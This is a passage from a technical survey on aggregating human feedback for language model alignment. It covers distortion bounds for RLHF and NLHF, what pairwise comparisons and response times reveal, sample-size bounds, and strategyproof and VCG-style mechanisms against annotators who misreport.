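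| Choice sharpness β | Chance of picking a response worth 0 over one worth 1 | Distortion of NLHF | Distortion of RLHF without a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12% | 1.31 | 1.45 to 1.72 |
| 4.6 | 1% | 2.34 | 3.15 to 5.50 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 5.00 | 8.03 to 25.0 |

The guarantees get worse as people choose more reliably, because someone who always picks the option they prefer reveals nothing about how strongly they prefer it. Gölz and colleagues consider 2.34 quite reasonable for a worst case, though it still allows a policy to deliver less than half of the achievable utility.

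These ratios also depend on the level of utilities, not just the gaps between them. Suppose the 80 per cent value y at 1 and x at 0.9, instead of 0.1 and 0. The gaps are unchanged, so the win rates are too, and choosing y still lowers average utility by 0.12. But the averages are now 0.92 for x and 0.8 for y, so the ratio is 1.15 instead of 2.5. High distortion requires most people to get little from any response, which seems unlikely for a chatbot whose answers are nearly all of some use.

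The analysis also assumes that everyone has the same β. This makes it possible to compare different people's utilities through their choices, but someone who answers carelessly then looks like someone who doesn't care much.

### Staying near the reference policy

In practice RLHF has to keep the policy near a reference policy, and this can make its distortion exponential in β. Gölz and colleagues prove it with an example that needs only three kinds of response. Call them P, Q and R:

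| Users | Utility of P | Utility of Q | Utility of R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority, a share 10/(10 + e^β) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Everyone else | 1/β | 0 | 1 |

At β = 10, the minority is about one user in 2,200. R has an average utility of almost 1, P has 0.1 and Q has 0.00045. P also beats Q 73 per cent of the time.

Suppose nearly all comparisons involve R. R almost always wins, but Q beats it 50 times in 100,000 because of the minority, while P beats it only 35 times. If R makes up more than about 99.94 per cent of the comparison pool, these rare wins outweigh the direct comparisons between P and Q, and Q gets a higher reward than P.

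This error can do harm only if the policy can't readily produce R, which has the highest reward. Suppose the reference policy produces P and Q about half the time each and R almost never. Gölz and colleagues limit the KL divergence to log 2, which is just enough to move all the probability onto P or onto Q, but far too little to make R common. RLHF therefore shifts the policy to Q, although P has about 220 times the average utility of Q. NLHF shifts it to P, because its training compares the two directly.

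The ratio in this example is e^β/(10β), which grows quickly with β but is only about 2.2 at β = 4.6, below NLHF's guarantee. The example also requires R to be extremely rare. If the reference policy produced R once in a million responses, by my calculation the same limit would let RLHF raise R's share to about 7 per cent, and at β = 10 the best allowed policy would be only about 1.3 times as good as RLHF's. The published proof sets R's probability below exp(−2e^β), which at β = 10 has about 19,000 zeros after the decimal point.

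Gölz and colleagues also prove that RLHF's distortion can be unbounded at any β if the two responses in each pair aren't drawn independently. This may matter for Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where users compare answers from two anonymous models. The site fits a Bradley–Terry model to their choices and shows new and highly ranked models more often. In principle, its top-ranked model could be much less useful on average than a lower-ranked one.

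### Is RLHF a decent utilitarian aligner?

*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026), a reply that Haghtalab co-wrote, reaches a more favourable conclusion. It attributes the exponential loss to a mismatch between the responses in the comparison data and those that the reference policy produces. It measures the mismatch by B, an upper limit on the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probabilities under the two distributions. For a representative range of penalty strengths, the paper proves that RLHF with reward clipping, which generally means cutting off scores beyond some limit, has distortion of order βB, ignoring logarithmic factors. When the two distributions match, the distortion is of order β, which is the best possible up to a constant factor.

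The two results are compatible. In the example with P, Q and R, the comparison data consist almost entirely of a response that the reference policy almost never produces. In the proof, B is at least about 2e^β, so βB is exponential in β too. Gölz and colleagues left open what happens when the distributions match, and Oko and colleagues answer this for clipped rewards.

Whether RLHF needs clipping to achieve the better bound remains unsettled, since Gölz and colleagues analysed it without clipping. The constant factor is also unsettled. The lower bound of 3.15 for unclipped RLHF at β = 4.6 still applies when the distributions match, so NLHF keeps a modest advantage in the worst case.

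The most important question is how large the mismatch is in real training. In a summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko and colleagues conclude that RLHF doesn't usually break down just because users have diverse preferences, and that the loss is fairly moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. A moderate loss is plausible when annotators judge the model's own responses, as they did for InstructGPT. It is less clear when developers reuse comparisons of other models' responses. A language model builds a response from tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the logarithms of their probabilities add up. If two models' log-probabilities differ by an average of 0.25 per token on a 400-token answer, the logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities for the whole answer is 100. At β = 4.6, a bound of order βB would then not rule out a large loss, although the actual loss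 could be far smaller.

### Choosing the lottery to limit the loss

A developer can also find the lottery with the lowest worst-case ratio over all utilities that fit the observed choices, instead of using a fixed voting rule.

Suppose the users in the 60/40 example always choose what they prefer, and each person's utilities are scaled to run from 0 to 1. A's total is then 60, but B's could be anything from 40 to 100, because the rankings don't show how much the 60 like B. The best total could therefore be 1.67 times the expected total if the system always produces A, or 1.5 times if it always produces B. Producing A with probability 5/11 and B otherwise limits this ratio to 1.22. The maximal lottery doesn't randomize here, because it mixes responses only when no Condorcet winner exists.

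Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik (2026) study this kind of optimised distortion in linear social choice, where each person's utility is a weighted sum of a response's known features. With linear utilities, ordinary comparisons can reveal strength of preference. Suppose the features of some response E are 80 per cent of A's plus 20 per cent of C's. Each of the 60 must then value E at exactly 0.8, so whether they prefer B to E shows whether B is worth more than 0.8 to them. In Harsanyi's framework, learning this would require a choice between lotteries.

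If the 60 prefer B to E, B's total is at least 88 and B is certainly the best choice. If they prefer E, B's total is at most 88, and the best lottery limits the factor to 1.19. This extra comparison would also distinguish the mild case from the strong one.

The inference depends on the assumption that utilities are linear in the features. If A is a full answer and C is a refusal, E might be an answer that turns into a refusal partway through. Users could dislike E more than either A or C, and would then prefer B to E even if they valued B very little.

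## Statistical efficiency: what feedback can reveal and how much of it is needed

Asking each annotator two questions instead of one can reveal things about a population that no number of single answers would show. The value of feedback therefore depends on what developers ask as well as how much they collect. It also depends on why annotators disagree, because a 60/40 split could come from people making mistakes or wanting different things.

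### Mistakes or different values

Suppose one of two responses really is better, and each of 101 people independently identifies it 55 per cent of the time. The majority is then right about 84 per cent of the time. With 1,001 people, it is right 99.9 per cent of the time. Condorcet's jury theorem generalises this result. If people are right more often than not and their mistakes are independent, the majority's chance of being right approaches 100 per cent as the group grows. If instead a weakness for confident-sounding answers makes each person right only 45 per cent of the time, the majority of 101 people is right only 16 per cent of the time, and larger groups do worse.

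On this view, a voting rule estimates the truth. Condorcet assumed that there is one true ranking, and that each person gets each pair right with the same probability p, which is above a half. Every preference that contradicts a ranking makes that ranking less likely by a factor of p/(1 − p), so the most likely ranking is the one that contradicts the fewest preferences. The Kemeny rule picks this ranking, as Peyton Young showed in 1988. In the 60/40 example, A over B over C contradicts 20 fewer preferences than B over A over C, so it is 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300, times as likely if p is 0.6. In 2005, Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm showed that the Borda count also gives the most likely answer under some model of independent errors, but that the Copeland rule doesn't under any such model.

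The 60/40 example doesn't fit Condorcet's assumptions, though. If everyone had a 40 per cent chance of ranking B and C in the wrong order, it would be practically impossible for all 100 to agree on that pair. Patterns like this can be evidence against the idea that all disagreement is error, but they can appear only when people compare at least three responses. When each person compares the same two responses only once, the labels are equally consistent with mistakes and with different values.

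Pooling labels is efficient if annotators share the same utilities. If ten annotators each judge a pair 20 times, the pooled win rate has a standard error of 3.5 percentage points, compared with 11 points for each annotator separately. If their utilities differ, the pooled win rate still precisely estimates how often people choose a response, but it can be a biased measure of average utility. For example, a minority with strong preferences and a majority with weak opposing ones can produce a tie even when average utility favors one response, and collecting more labels makes the estimate more precise without removing this bias.

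Forced choices add another ambiguity, since someone with no preference still has to pick a response. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) separates lasting differences between people from indifference hidden by forced choices, and treats telling them apart as a more basic problem than learning what each group wants.

### Learning the average reward

If the differences are real, a developer who wants one policy has to choose what it should maximise. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, divide people into types, each with its own reward function. People of each type choose between responses according to a Bradley–Terry model with that type's reward.

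One argument for the average reward across users as the right target starts from the fact that comparisons don't fix the zero point of any user type's rewards. A rule for combining rewards should therefore rank the responses in the same order wherever those zeros are. Under mild conditions, only a weighted sum does this, which rules out maximin and Nash welfare. Unequal weights would need a special justification, which leaves the plain average.

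This is a good argument about what comparisons can support, but it doesn't show that maximin is the wrong goal. A developer with independent evidence about who is badly off could still use maximin. Shirali and colleagues themselves say that the choice is social and political, and that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more weight.

Standard training follows Borda scores instead of average rewards. Unlike average rewards, Borda scores depend on which responses annotators compare. Shirali and colleagues examined 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys and found that changing how often each option appeared in the comparisons could change the Borda ranking for 306 of them and the top option for 136.

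Anonymous labels can't reveal the average reward, so the developer needs to know something about who gave them. Even knowing which pairs of labels came from the same person helps. Let Δ be one person's reward gap between two responses. Ordinary training treats the win rate as σ(average Δ), but the real win rate is the average of σ(Δ). A closer approximation is

win rate ≈ σ(average Δ) + ½ × σ″(average Δ) × (variance of Δ across people)

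where σ″ is the second derivative of the logistic function, which measures how sharply it curves. Anonymous labels don't reveal the variance, but linked labels do. If people who choose one response tend to make the same choice when asked again, their disagreement with others is lasting. If their second answer is unrelated to their first, it is noise. Shirali and colleagues train a model to predict both answers together, estimate the variance from it, and add the correction to DPO.

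In a simulation with three types of user, ordinary DPO favoured a compromise response, while the corrected version favoured the responses with the highest average reward. A stronger correction than the formula recommends worked even better, probably because the logistic curve flattens strong preferences and so the method underestimates the variance. In the earlier population, where 20 per cent strongly prefer x and 80 per cent slightly prefer y, the average gap alone would give x a predicted win rate of 65 per cent. The correction lowers this to 61 per cent, but the true figure is 50 per cent.

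### Why a direct loss must ignore disagreement

Shirali and colleagues also consider a much richer dataset, in which someone from every type labels every pair. A direct method, which trains the policy on labels without a separate reward model, can then learn the average reward correctly, but only by discarding every pair on which the types disagree.

Unanimous pairs are enough because Bradley–Terry odds multiply. If a person's reward gap between y and z is Δ, the odds that they pick y are e^Δ to 1. The odds that everyone picks y, rather than everyone picking z, are e raised to the sum of all the gaps. A Bradley–Terry model fitted only to unanimous verdicts therefore recovers the total gap, and dividing by the number of types gives the average.

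Split verdicts don't have this property. The table compares two populations of three equally common types. The types' gaps in favour of y are 3, −1 and −1 in the first population and 1, 0 and 0 in the second, so both total 1.

| | Gaps 3, −1, −1 | Gaps 1, 0, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| All three pick y | 6.9% | 18.3% |
| All three pick z | 2.5% | 6.7% |
| Only the first type picks y | 50.9% | 18.3% |
| Any other split | 39.7% | 56.7% |
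| Win rate of y | 49.7% | 57.7% |

In both populations, 73 per cent of unanimous verdicts favour y. But the overall win rates differ, and in the first population z wins slightly more often than y, although y has the higher average reward.

A policy trained directly on the labels has only one number for this pair, the gap between its implied scores, and that number should be the same for both populations. If the verdict "only the first type picks y" raised or lowered the gap during training, its effect would be much larger in the first population, where that verdict is nearly three times as common. Other split verdicts might cancel this effect in one population, but they can't cancel it in every population with the same total. The gap can therefore be right for all of them only if split verdicts have no effect on it.

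Shirali and colleagues prove this conflict for more than three types and for any loss that depends on the responses only through their probabilities under the trained and reference policies. If such a loss is consistent, meaning that minimizing it yields the best policy given unlimited data, it can't use any information from pairs on which the types disagree. With many types, this wastes almost all the data. For example, if ten types are all nearly indifferent between the two responses in each pair, they all agree on about one pair in 500, so each usable pair requires about 5,000 labels, at ten per pair.

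A developer can avoid this problem by giving up the direct approach and instead training a reward model for each type, averaging the rewards, using the average to relabel the data, and then running DPO. This method can use every label because the separate models record how the total is divided between types. It takes more training and storage, and it works only if the developer can identify the types and learn their rewards. The result therefore shows a limit of the popular direct approach, not that learning from people who disagree is always inefficient.

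In a larger experiment, Shirali and colleagues relabelled an existing set of chatbot conversations using three simulated types of annotator, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. A reward model trained on anonymous labels agreed with the true average reward on 89.6 per cent of test pairs, and one trained on unanimous labels agreed on 93.9 per cent. For policies trained directly on the labels, the figures were 67.4 and 71.7 per cent. The researchers kept drawing labels for each pair until the three types agreed, so the experiment measures how much bias the method removes but does not count the labels it discards.

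### What a second answer reveals

Objectives that account for inequality require more information than average utility. Halpern and colleagues describe two responses, one worth 2 to everyone and the other worth 3 to half of people and 1 to the rest. Both have the same average utility, but Nash welfare favours the first. If each annotator makes one comparison, each response wins half the time. The same would happen if everyone were indifferent, so we can't tell from the labels whether one of the responses divides people.

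*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) shows what one answer per person can and can't reveal when utilities are linear. Each person's utility is a weighted sum of a response's features, with the weight vector scaled to length 1. The developer picks a random direction in the space of features, finds two responses that differ in that direction, and asks one person which is better. The answer shows which way along that direction the person's utility increases.

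The average of the directions a person would favour across all possible questions points along their weights, because the questions are symmetrical around that direction. This average has the same length for everyone. A developer can therefore ask each person a single question, average the favoured directions and rescale the result to get the population's average weights. Those weights are enough to find the response with the highest average utility.

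This is consistent with the earlier result that win rates don't identify average utility, because scaling everyone's weights to the same length assumes that everyone cares equally strongly overall. Under that assumption, answers about many different pairs show how each group divides its concern between features. Like range normalisation, this scaling makes the problem solvable by leaving out differences in how much people have at stake.

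One answer per person can't show how much utilities vary between people. Suppose half the population has some set of weights on the features of a response and the other half has the exact opposite. Every question then splits people evenly, whatever the weights are. Two answers from each person reveal much more. If people are divided over how much detail they want, anyone who picks the more detailed response once will pick it again, and a division over any other feature will show up in the same way.

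Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per person determine the whole distribution of weights, so in principle a developer could use these comparisons to pursue any of the welfare objectives in this report. Reversing a person's weights reverses their answer to any single question. Answers to single questions therefore determine only the population averages that change sign when everyone's weights are reversed. The product of two answers stays the same under this reversal, and these products determine the remaining averages.

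A single graded question can do as much. If each person says whether they prefer one response by more than a fixed amount, the answers determine the whole distribution for almost any such amount. They distinguish indifferent people, who say no, from people with strong opposing views, who say yes to one response or the other. Many datasets already record whether a preference is strong or weak. But the method requires everyone to mean the same thing by "strong" and the developer to control exactly how far apart the two responses are.

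All these results assume that the developer can produce a pair of responses that differ in any chosen direction. *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik, 2024) shows that a method can efficiently recover the weights behind one person's choices if it chooses which comparisons to ask about. If it can't choose them, it can still learn to predict the person's future choices, but for many kinds of data it can't recover the weights, even if the person never makes a mistake. Predictive accuracy, which developers commonly use to test reward models, can therefore be a poor guide to whether the model has learned what people value.

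### Choosing among three responses

Another option is to show people three responses at once and ask them to pick the best. This would distinguish the two earlier populations, which ranked long, medium and short answers differently but had win rates of 50 per cent for every pair. Nobody in the first population would pick the medium answer, but half of the second would.

*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) proves a general version of this for a probit model, in which utilities follow a joint normal distribution and may be correlated. For example, people who like one detailed answer probably like others. Pairwise comparisons can't reveal these correlations. With three responses, the model has two gaps in average utility and three measures of how much those gaps vary between people. One of these five numbers only sets the scale, which leaves four unknowns and only three win rates to estimate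 them from. According to Halpern and colleagues, best-of-three choices recover essentially the whole distribution under suitable conditions.

Chidambaram and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for DPO. As An and Du summarise it, when hidden groups have systematically different preferences, labels that compare two responses can mix those preferences so that no method can separate them without further structure. Chidambaram and colleagues recommend ternary preferences, which compare three responses at a time.

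Three-way choices can't always distinguish between different mixtures of groups in a population. *Learning Mixed Multinomial Logit Model from Ordinal Data* (2014) models each group with a generalisation of the Bradley–Terry model to longer lists, and gives an example of two different mixtures that produce exactly the same three-way comparisons. The positive results depend on assumptions that exclude such cases, and real annotators may not satisfy those assumptions.

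### Response times

The time an annotator takes to choose may give some information about strength of feeling, without an extra question. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses this time, starting from the drift-diffusion model from psychology, which represents a decision as a running total of noisy evidence. The total drifts at a rate v, equal to the person's utility gap between the two responses. The person chooses one response when the total reaches b and the other when it reaches −b.

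If we ignore the timing, this is exactly a Bradley–Terry model with choice sharpness 2b. But people with strong preferences decide faster. In the population where 20 per cent have intense preferences and 80 per cent have mild ones, the minority would answer about two and a half times as fast on average, which breaks the apparent tie.

Echenique and colleagues derive a weight w(t) for an answer that takes time t. If each answer counts as +w(t) or −w(t), depending on the choice, the expected value of the average is the true average utility gap, whatever the distribution of preferences. For quick answers, the weight is close to b/t − 1/b, so an answer given in half the time counts more than twice as much. For very slow answers, the weight approaches zero. The threshold b is unknown, but the shortest response times reveal it, because the time a very quick decision takes depends mainly on how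 far the total must go to reach the threshold.

The method works even if each anonymous person answers only once. Echenique and colleagues extend it to linear utilities and prove that, with unlimited data, it finds the response with the highest average utility, which removes the distortion that is unavoidable with choices alone.

They tested it on 13,793 decisions by 98 people choosing between a smaller payment today and a larger one later. They treated the data as anonymous and compared each method's estimate with the average of 98 individually fitted preferences. With 5,000 decisions, the estimate that used response times had a cosine similarity of about 0.998 to this average (an error in direction of about 4 degrees), compared with 0.993 to 0.994 for choices alone (about 6 to 7 degrees). The improvement was modest, and choices alone did fairly well.

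Judging chatbot answers is also a messier task, because a 356-word answer takes longer to read than a 53-word one, and an annotator might pause to check a fact or answer an email. Echenique and colleagues discuss adjusting for time not spent on the decision, but estimating reading time for every pair would be difficult. The method also assumes that everyone has the same threshold b, so someone who is more cautious will take longer and count for less. Standard preference datasets don't record response times, so it is hard to test how serious these problems are. Recording response times would be easy, and comparing them with stated strength of preference would be a sensible first test.

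### How many people and how many labels

Even when the data identify the right quantity, a developer has only a finite sample. Gölz and colleagues give error bounds for Borda and NLHF with n users who each make d comparisons among m responses. With D as their distortion bound from before, they show that NLHF achieves at least

(best average utility)/D − error

For Borda, the divisor is D². The largest part of the error for NLHF is proportional to

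(1/β) × √[log(mn) / (n × min(1, dμ²))]

where μ is the share of the rarest response in the comparison pool. Borda's error shrinks at nearly the same rate. Up to logarithms, four times as many users halve this part of the error. If all m responses are equally common, μ is 1/m, and with one comparison per user the error grows in proportion to m/√n. Going from 10 responses to 100 therefore takes about 100 times as many users for the same guarantee. More data removes the error term, but it doesn't improve D.

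The formula also shows that more labels can't fully replace more people. Once each user makes about 1/μ² comparisons, further comparisons by the same users don't improve the bound. To see why, suppose 60 per cent of a population prefers one response, and a developer randomly samples 40 people, the number of contractors who worked on InstructGPT. If people's views are settled, the estimate of that 60 per cent has a standard error of almost 8 percentage points, even if each person answers a thousand times.

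Objectives that protect small groups need more data, because the developer has to learn each group's preferences accurately. In 10,000 random labels, a group that makes up 1 per cent of the population provides only about 100. A win rate estimated from those labels has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, ten times the figure for the whole population. In *Provable Multi-Party Reinforcement Learning with Diverse Human Feedback*, Zhong and colleagues (2024) prove sample-size bounds for utilitarian, Nash and leximin objectives. Their method learns a separate reward for each party while drawing on what the parties have in common, and it needs more data than learning for a single party.

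These bounds assume a fixed list of responses, but a language model also has to handle prompts that no annotator has seen. *Representative Social Choice* (Qiu, 2024) models this as sampling both people and issues, such as prompts with two possible responses. The developer draws issues at random according to their importance, asks a randomly chosen person about each one, and picks a decision rule from a set of candidates. The rule gives an answer on every issue, including those not sampled.

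The danger is that a flexible rule can fit the sample without fitting the population. Qiu measures flexibility by the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is the largest number of issues on which the candidate rules can produce every possible combination of answers. For issues with two outcomes, every candidate's agreement with the sample is within ε of its agreement with the population, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the number of samples is at least

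(c/ε²) × V × [log V + log(1/ε) + log(1/δ)]

where V is the VC dimension and c is a constant. The candidate that agrees most with the sample is then within 2ε of the best candidate, because the sample could overrate the former by ε and underrate the latter by ε.

The size of the population doesn't appear in this formula, so a sample can represent a million people as well as a thousand. The number of labels required grows with the flexibility of the rule. For a linear reward, V is about the number of features, so doubling the features slightly more than doubles the labels required. For a large neural network, V is so big that the bound is probably useless, although such networks often generalise well in practice. The formula also assumes that samples are independent, which they aren't when a small group of annotators labels thousands of prompts.

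For issues with more than two outcomes, Qiu proves a similar bound for rules that give points for each position in a person's ranking. The number of samples needed grows with the number of issues, so the bound is of little use for prompts outside a fixed list. He also proves that sampling doesn't avoid Arrow's theorem. With three or more outcomes and no restriction on the candidates, no rule based on a sample can meet probabilistic versions of Pareto efficiency and independence together with a convergence condition.

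Qiu's two-outcome result measures agreement as the share of people who side with the rule, averaged over issues. A representative sample therefore helps the developer follow the majority accurately but doesn't protect a permanent minority.

### Errors that more data won't fix

In *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment*, Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025) object to training systems on observed human preferences before release. Most of the biases that survey statisticians worry about don't shrink as the sample grows. The people a developer recruits may differ from the people who will use the model, and those who decline to take part may differ from those who agree. Annotators may favour whichever response they see first, and their choices may be a poor measure of what the developer wanted to learn, such as whether an answer is helpful. Training then builds these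 errors into the model, where they are hard to separate from everything else it has learned.

They propose instead to train models on explicit principles and to use observed behaviour mainly to adjust them after release. They argue that people are better at stating rational principles than at following them. They also worry that human preferences would confine AI systems to a human point of view and make them miss scientific discoveries. This worry seems stronger for a system that searches for new physics than for a chatbot, which is largely meant to give people what they find useful.

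Collecting more feedback doesn't remove systematic errors, but they can sometimes be corrected. Suppose 10 per cent of annotators always choose the first response they see. If the developer shows the responses in random order, a true win rate of 60 per cent becomes 59 per cent, and a developer who knows the 10 per cent figure can correct for it. An unrepresentative sample is harder to correct, because weighting annotators by age or country helps only if those traits explain their disagreements.

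Someone has to choose the explicit principles, and Halpern and colleagues point out that a constitution for an AI system is itself the result of combining people's preferences over principles. Someone must also decide what to do when the principles conflict, as Arrow's conditions do. Adjusting a model after release relies on feedback from users who choose to give it, so it has many of the same biases, although its effects may be easier to reverse.

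Rodemann and colleagues' case is more convincing for choosing an aggregation rule than for determining the preferences it aggregates. A developer can defend a rule by the principles it satisfies, and watching what annotators click won't settle whether the rule should respect unanimity or protect minorities. But a developer can't work out from principles whether people would rather read 356 words about necklaces or 53. Asking them is still the best way to find out, despite the errors involved.

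## When people give feedback strategically

The methods so far assume that people report their preferences truthfully, but people can sometimes get a better result by lying. In the 60/40 example, B wins the Borda count with a score of 0.7 against A's 0.6. Suppose 21 of the 60 users who want A falsely rank B last. B's win rate against C then falls from 100 to 79 per cent, which lowers B's Borda score to 0.595, so A wins. The other 40 users can't respond by ranking A lower, because they already rank it last.

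The same lie works on a reward model, because fitting one amounts to a Borda count under idealised conditions. The 21 only have to pick C over B whenever they compare the two. If the reference policy gives the three responses equal probability and the penalty weight λ is 0.1, their lie cuts B's share of the policy's output from 95 to 46 per cent. If all 60 lie, A's share rises to 94 per cent. C then gets the other 6 per cent and B almost nothing, although everyone prefers B to C.

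Lying can also backfire. In the earlier example with long, medium, flawed and short answers, the medium answer wins. If the supporters of long and short answers both try to hurt it by ranking the flawed answer above it, the flawed answer wins.

### What honesty rules out

A rule is strategyproof if no one can gain by misreporting their preferences. Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 independently proved that if a voting rule picks one winner from everyone's rankings, and at least three alternatives can win, the rule is strategyproof only if one person's favourite always wins. Such a rule is called a dictatorship.

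The reason is closely related to Arrow's theorem. Suppose one person moves C in their ranking, keeps A and B in the same order, and thereby changes the winner from A to B. If they prefer B to A, they gain by reporting the second ranking when the first is true. If they prefer A to B, they gain by reporting the first when the second is true. Under a strategyproof rule, therefore, moving C can't change the winner from A to B. This requirement resembles Arrow's independence condition and leads to a dictator in much the same way.

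The theorem has exceptions for simpler choices. Majority voting between two responses is strategyproof, and so is choosing the median of people's favourite lengths if their preferences are single-peaked. Someone who wants 100 words when the median is 200 gains nothing by asking for 50, and asking for more than 200 can only raise the median.

In 1977 Gibbard extended the analysis to rules that turn rankings into lotteries. He proved that every such strategyproof rule is a random mixture of two types of rule. One type depends on a single person's ranking, and the other chooses only between two fixed alternatives. Drawing two responses at random and holding a majority vote between them is a mixture of rules of the second type. In the 60/40 example, it chooses A two-thirds of the time and B one-third. But if we add a fourth response that everyone ranks just below C, one draw in six pairs those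 two, and C wins even though everyone prefers B.

If a rule must also never produce a response when everyone prefers another, it has to be a random dictatorship. Treating people equally then means giving each person the same chance of being the dictator. But random dictatorship can leave everyone worse off than another policy would, as it did in the choice between long, medium and short answers. So a rule based on rankings can't guarantee both honest feedback and efficiency over lotteries unless it always lets the same person decide.

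These results assume that people might rank the alternatives in any order. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* shows that more rules are strategyproof when a model makes many choices between two responses and each person's utility is a sum over those choices. A developer can then settle each choice by a separate vote, as long as added support never counts against a response. The paper also proves that ordinary RLHF approaches such a rule if annotators always pick the response they prefer and RLHF meets the earlier conditions for proportionality.

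Under these conditions, falsely voting for C over B is as bad for the voter as if the model had really followed that vote. In the 60/40 example, lying benefits the voter because strong optimisation pushes the policy towards whichever response has the highest score. Optimising the reward less strongly should therefore reduce the incentive to lie, as well as making the policy more proportional.

### How one annotator can move the policy

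*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies annotators who care about the final policy and so compare responses as if they had different preferences. It models each annotator's reward as a weighted sum of a response's features.

In one of their examples, two people disagree about two features, here called detail and humour. A balanced answer scores 0.5 on each, and a dry answer scores 0.75 on detail and 0 on humour. The first person values only detail and the second only humour. If both are honest, the balanced answer wins with a total utility of 1 against 0.75. If the first person pretends to dislike humour as much as they like detail, the balanced answer's reported total falls to 0.5 and the dry answer wins. The lie raises the first person's utility from 0.5 to 0.75 and lowers the second's from 0.5 to 0. A similar lie works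 against MaxMin-RLHF.

In the worst case, a single dishonest annotator can provably destroy almost all the achievable welfare under a method that maximises total reported reward. The liar claims to care intensely about a feature that matters to nobody, and the policy switches to a response that has a lot of it. In the proof, every other annotator has a weak preference, and together they care only about as much as the liar claims to. If the others had strong preferences, one person's exaggeration would have far less effect.

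Annotators can exaggerate without choosing a response they like less. In the mild case of the 60/40 example, noisy choices favoured B because the 60 only slightly prefer A and often pick B. If they always pick A, it wins 60 per cent of those comparisons, and NLHF without a penalty chooses it. Each of the 60 gains 0.1, each of the 40 loses 1, and total utility falls from 94 to 60. The earlier guarantees on lost welfare relied on people with weak preferences answering inconsistently, but here the 60 have a reason to answer consistently.

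Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, any strategyproof method can in the worst case produce only 1/k of the best achievable welfare, where k is the number of annotators. Suppose ten annotators each have a different favourite response, worth 1 to them and nothing to anyone else, and all share a second choice worth 0.99 to each. The shared second choice gives a total of 9.9, but random dictatorship always picks somebody's favourite, for a total of 1. The bound is this low because it allows for such extreme preferences. Random dictatorship lost far less welfare on the four sets of real choices described earlier.

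### The pessimistic median

Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid the bound by adding an assumption and using medians. Their method has four steps:

1. Estimate each annotator's feature weights separately from that person's comparisons.
2. Put a confidence set around each estimate, containing all the weights that fit the data reasonably well.
3. For every combination of weights from these sets, take the median weight on each feature across annotators.
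4. Choose the policy whose reward is highest under the least favourable of these medians.

Suppose three annotators give a feature weights of 1, 2 and −5. The sum is −2, so maximising total reward would reduce the feature, whereas using the median, 1, would increase it. If the third annotator claims a weight of −500, the median doesn't change. They could change it only by claiming a weight above 1, which would move the median further from what they want.

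The extra assumption is that the policy can adjust the average level of each feature independently. The best policy then depends only on whether each median is positive or negative, so lying about one feature can't get someone a better result on another. The 60/40 example doesn't meet this condition if each response has its own feature, because making A more likely makes B or C less likely. Real features such as detail and brevity also conflict.

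With exact knowledge of the reported weights, the method is strategyproof. With finite data, estimation errors can change the sign of a median, so lying may still pay a little. The most an annotator can gain is roughly proportional to

κ × √(d/n)

where d is the number of features, n is the number of comparisons per annotator, and κ measures how poorly those comparisons cover the features that any possible policy might produce. Standard guarantees for RLHF need good coverage only of the best policy. This one needs more because a lie could steer training towards any policy. The annotator can't affect κ, since it depends on which pairs the developer assigns and not on the answers.

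If annotators are honest, the loss of welfare is at most about

√(d/k) + κ* × k × √(d/n)

up to constants and logarithms, where κ* measures coverage of the best policy alone. The first term shrinks as more people take part, but the second grows. Keeping the second term fixed with ten times as many annotators requires a hundred times as many comparisons from each of them.

The first term is also too optimistic for some populations. Its proof treats the median weight as an estimate of the average, which is reasonable if preferences are symmetric but not if they are skewed. If 80 per cent of annotators give a feature a weight of 0.1 and 20 per cent give it −1, the median is 0.1 but the average is −0.12, and adding more annotators doesn't close the gap. The method resists exaggeration by ignoring how strongly people feel, so it also ignores a minority with a genuinely large stake. Kleine Buening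 and colleagues support the method with theory but no experiments.

### Charging people for influence

Payments can also encourage honesty by making exaggeration expensive. The classic method is the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, which chooses the outcome with the highest total reported value and charges each participant for the loss their participation causes the others.

Suppose three hospitals share a medical model, and the developer can train either a cautious version or a concise one. The table shows how much each hospital values each version, in thousands of dollars.

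| Hospital | Cautious | Concise | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 0 | 30 | 10 |
| Third | 0 | 40 | 20 |

The concise version wins 70 to 50. Without the second hospital, the cautious version would have won 50 to 40, and the other two hospitals would have got a total value of 50 instead of 40. The second hospital therefore pays the difference of 10, and the third pays 20 by the same reasoning. The first pays nothing because its report doesn't change the result.

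If the first hospital claims a value of 80, it gets the cautious version but has to pay 70 for something worth 50 to it. In general, a participant's payoff is

own value of the outcome + the others' reported values of it − the best total the others could have had alone

The participant can't affect the last term. If the participant is honest, the mechanism picks the outcome that maximises the sum of the first two terms, so no lie can improve the payoff.

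This protection works against only one liar at a time. If the second and third hospitals both claim a value of 60, either claim alone is enough to win, so neither hospital pays anything. Stanford's *Aggregation* lists such collusion and fake identities among VCG's weaknesses. If the third hospital faced only the first, it would normally lose by 50 to 40, but it could register twice, claim 60 each time and get the concise version free.

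In *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) apply the idea to a platform that trains one language model for several groups. Each group submits a reward model and its number of members. The platform maximises the groups' total reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. The paper proves that, without payments, a group can usually benefit from misreporting. For example, it can understate how much it values its least favourite response, which makes its preferred responses more likely. The paper's payment rule makes honesty the best strategy. It resembles VCG but counts the penalty alongside the other groups' rewards.

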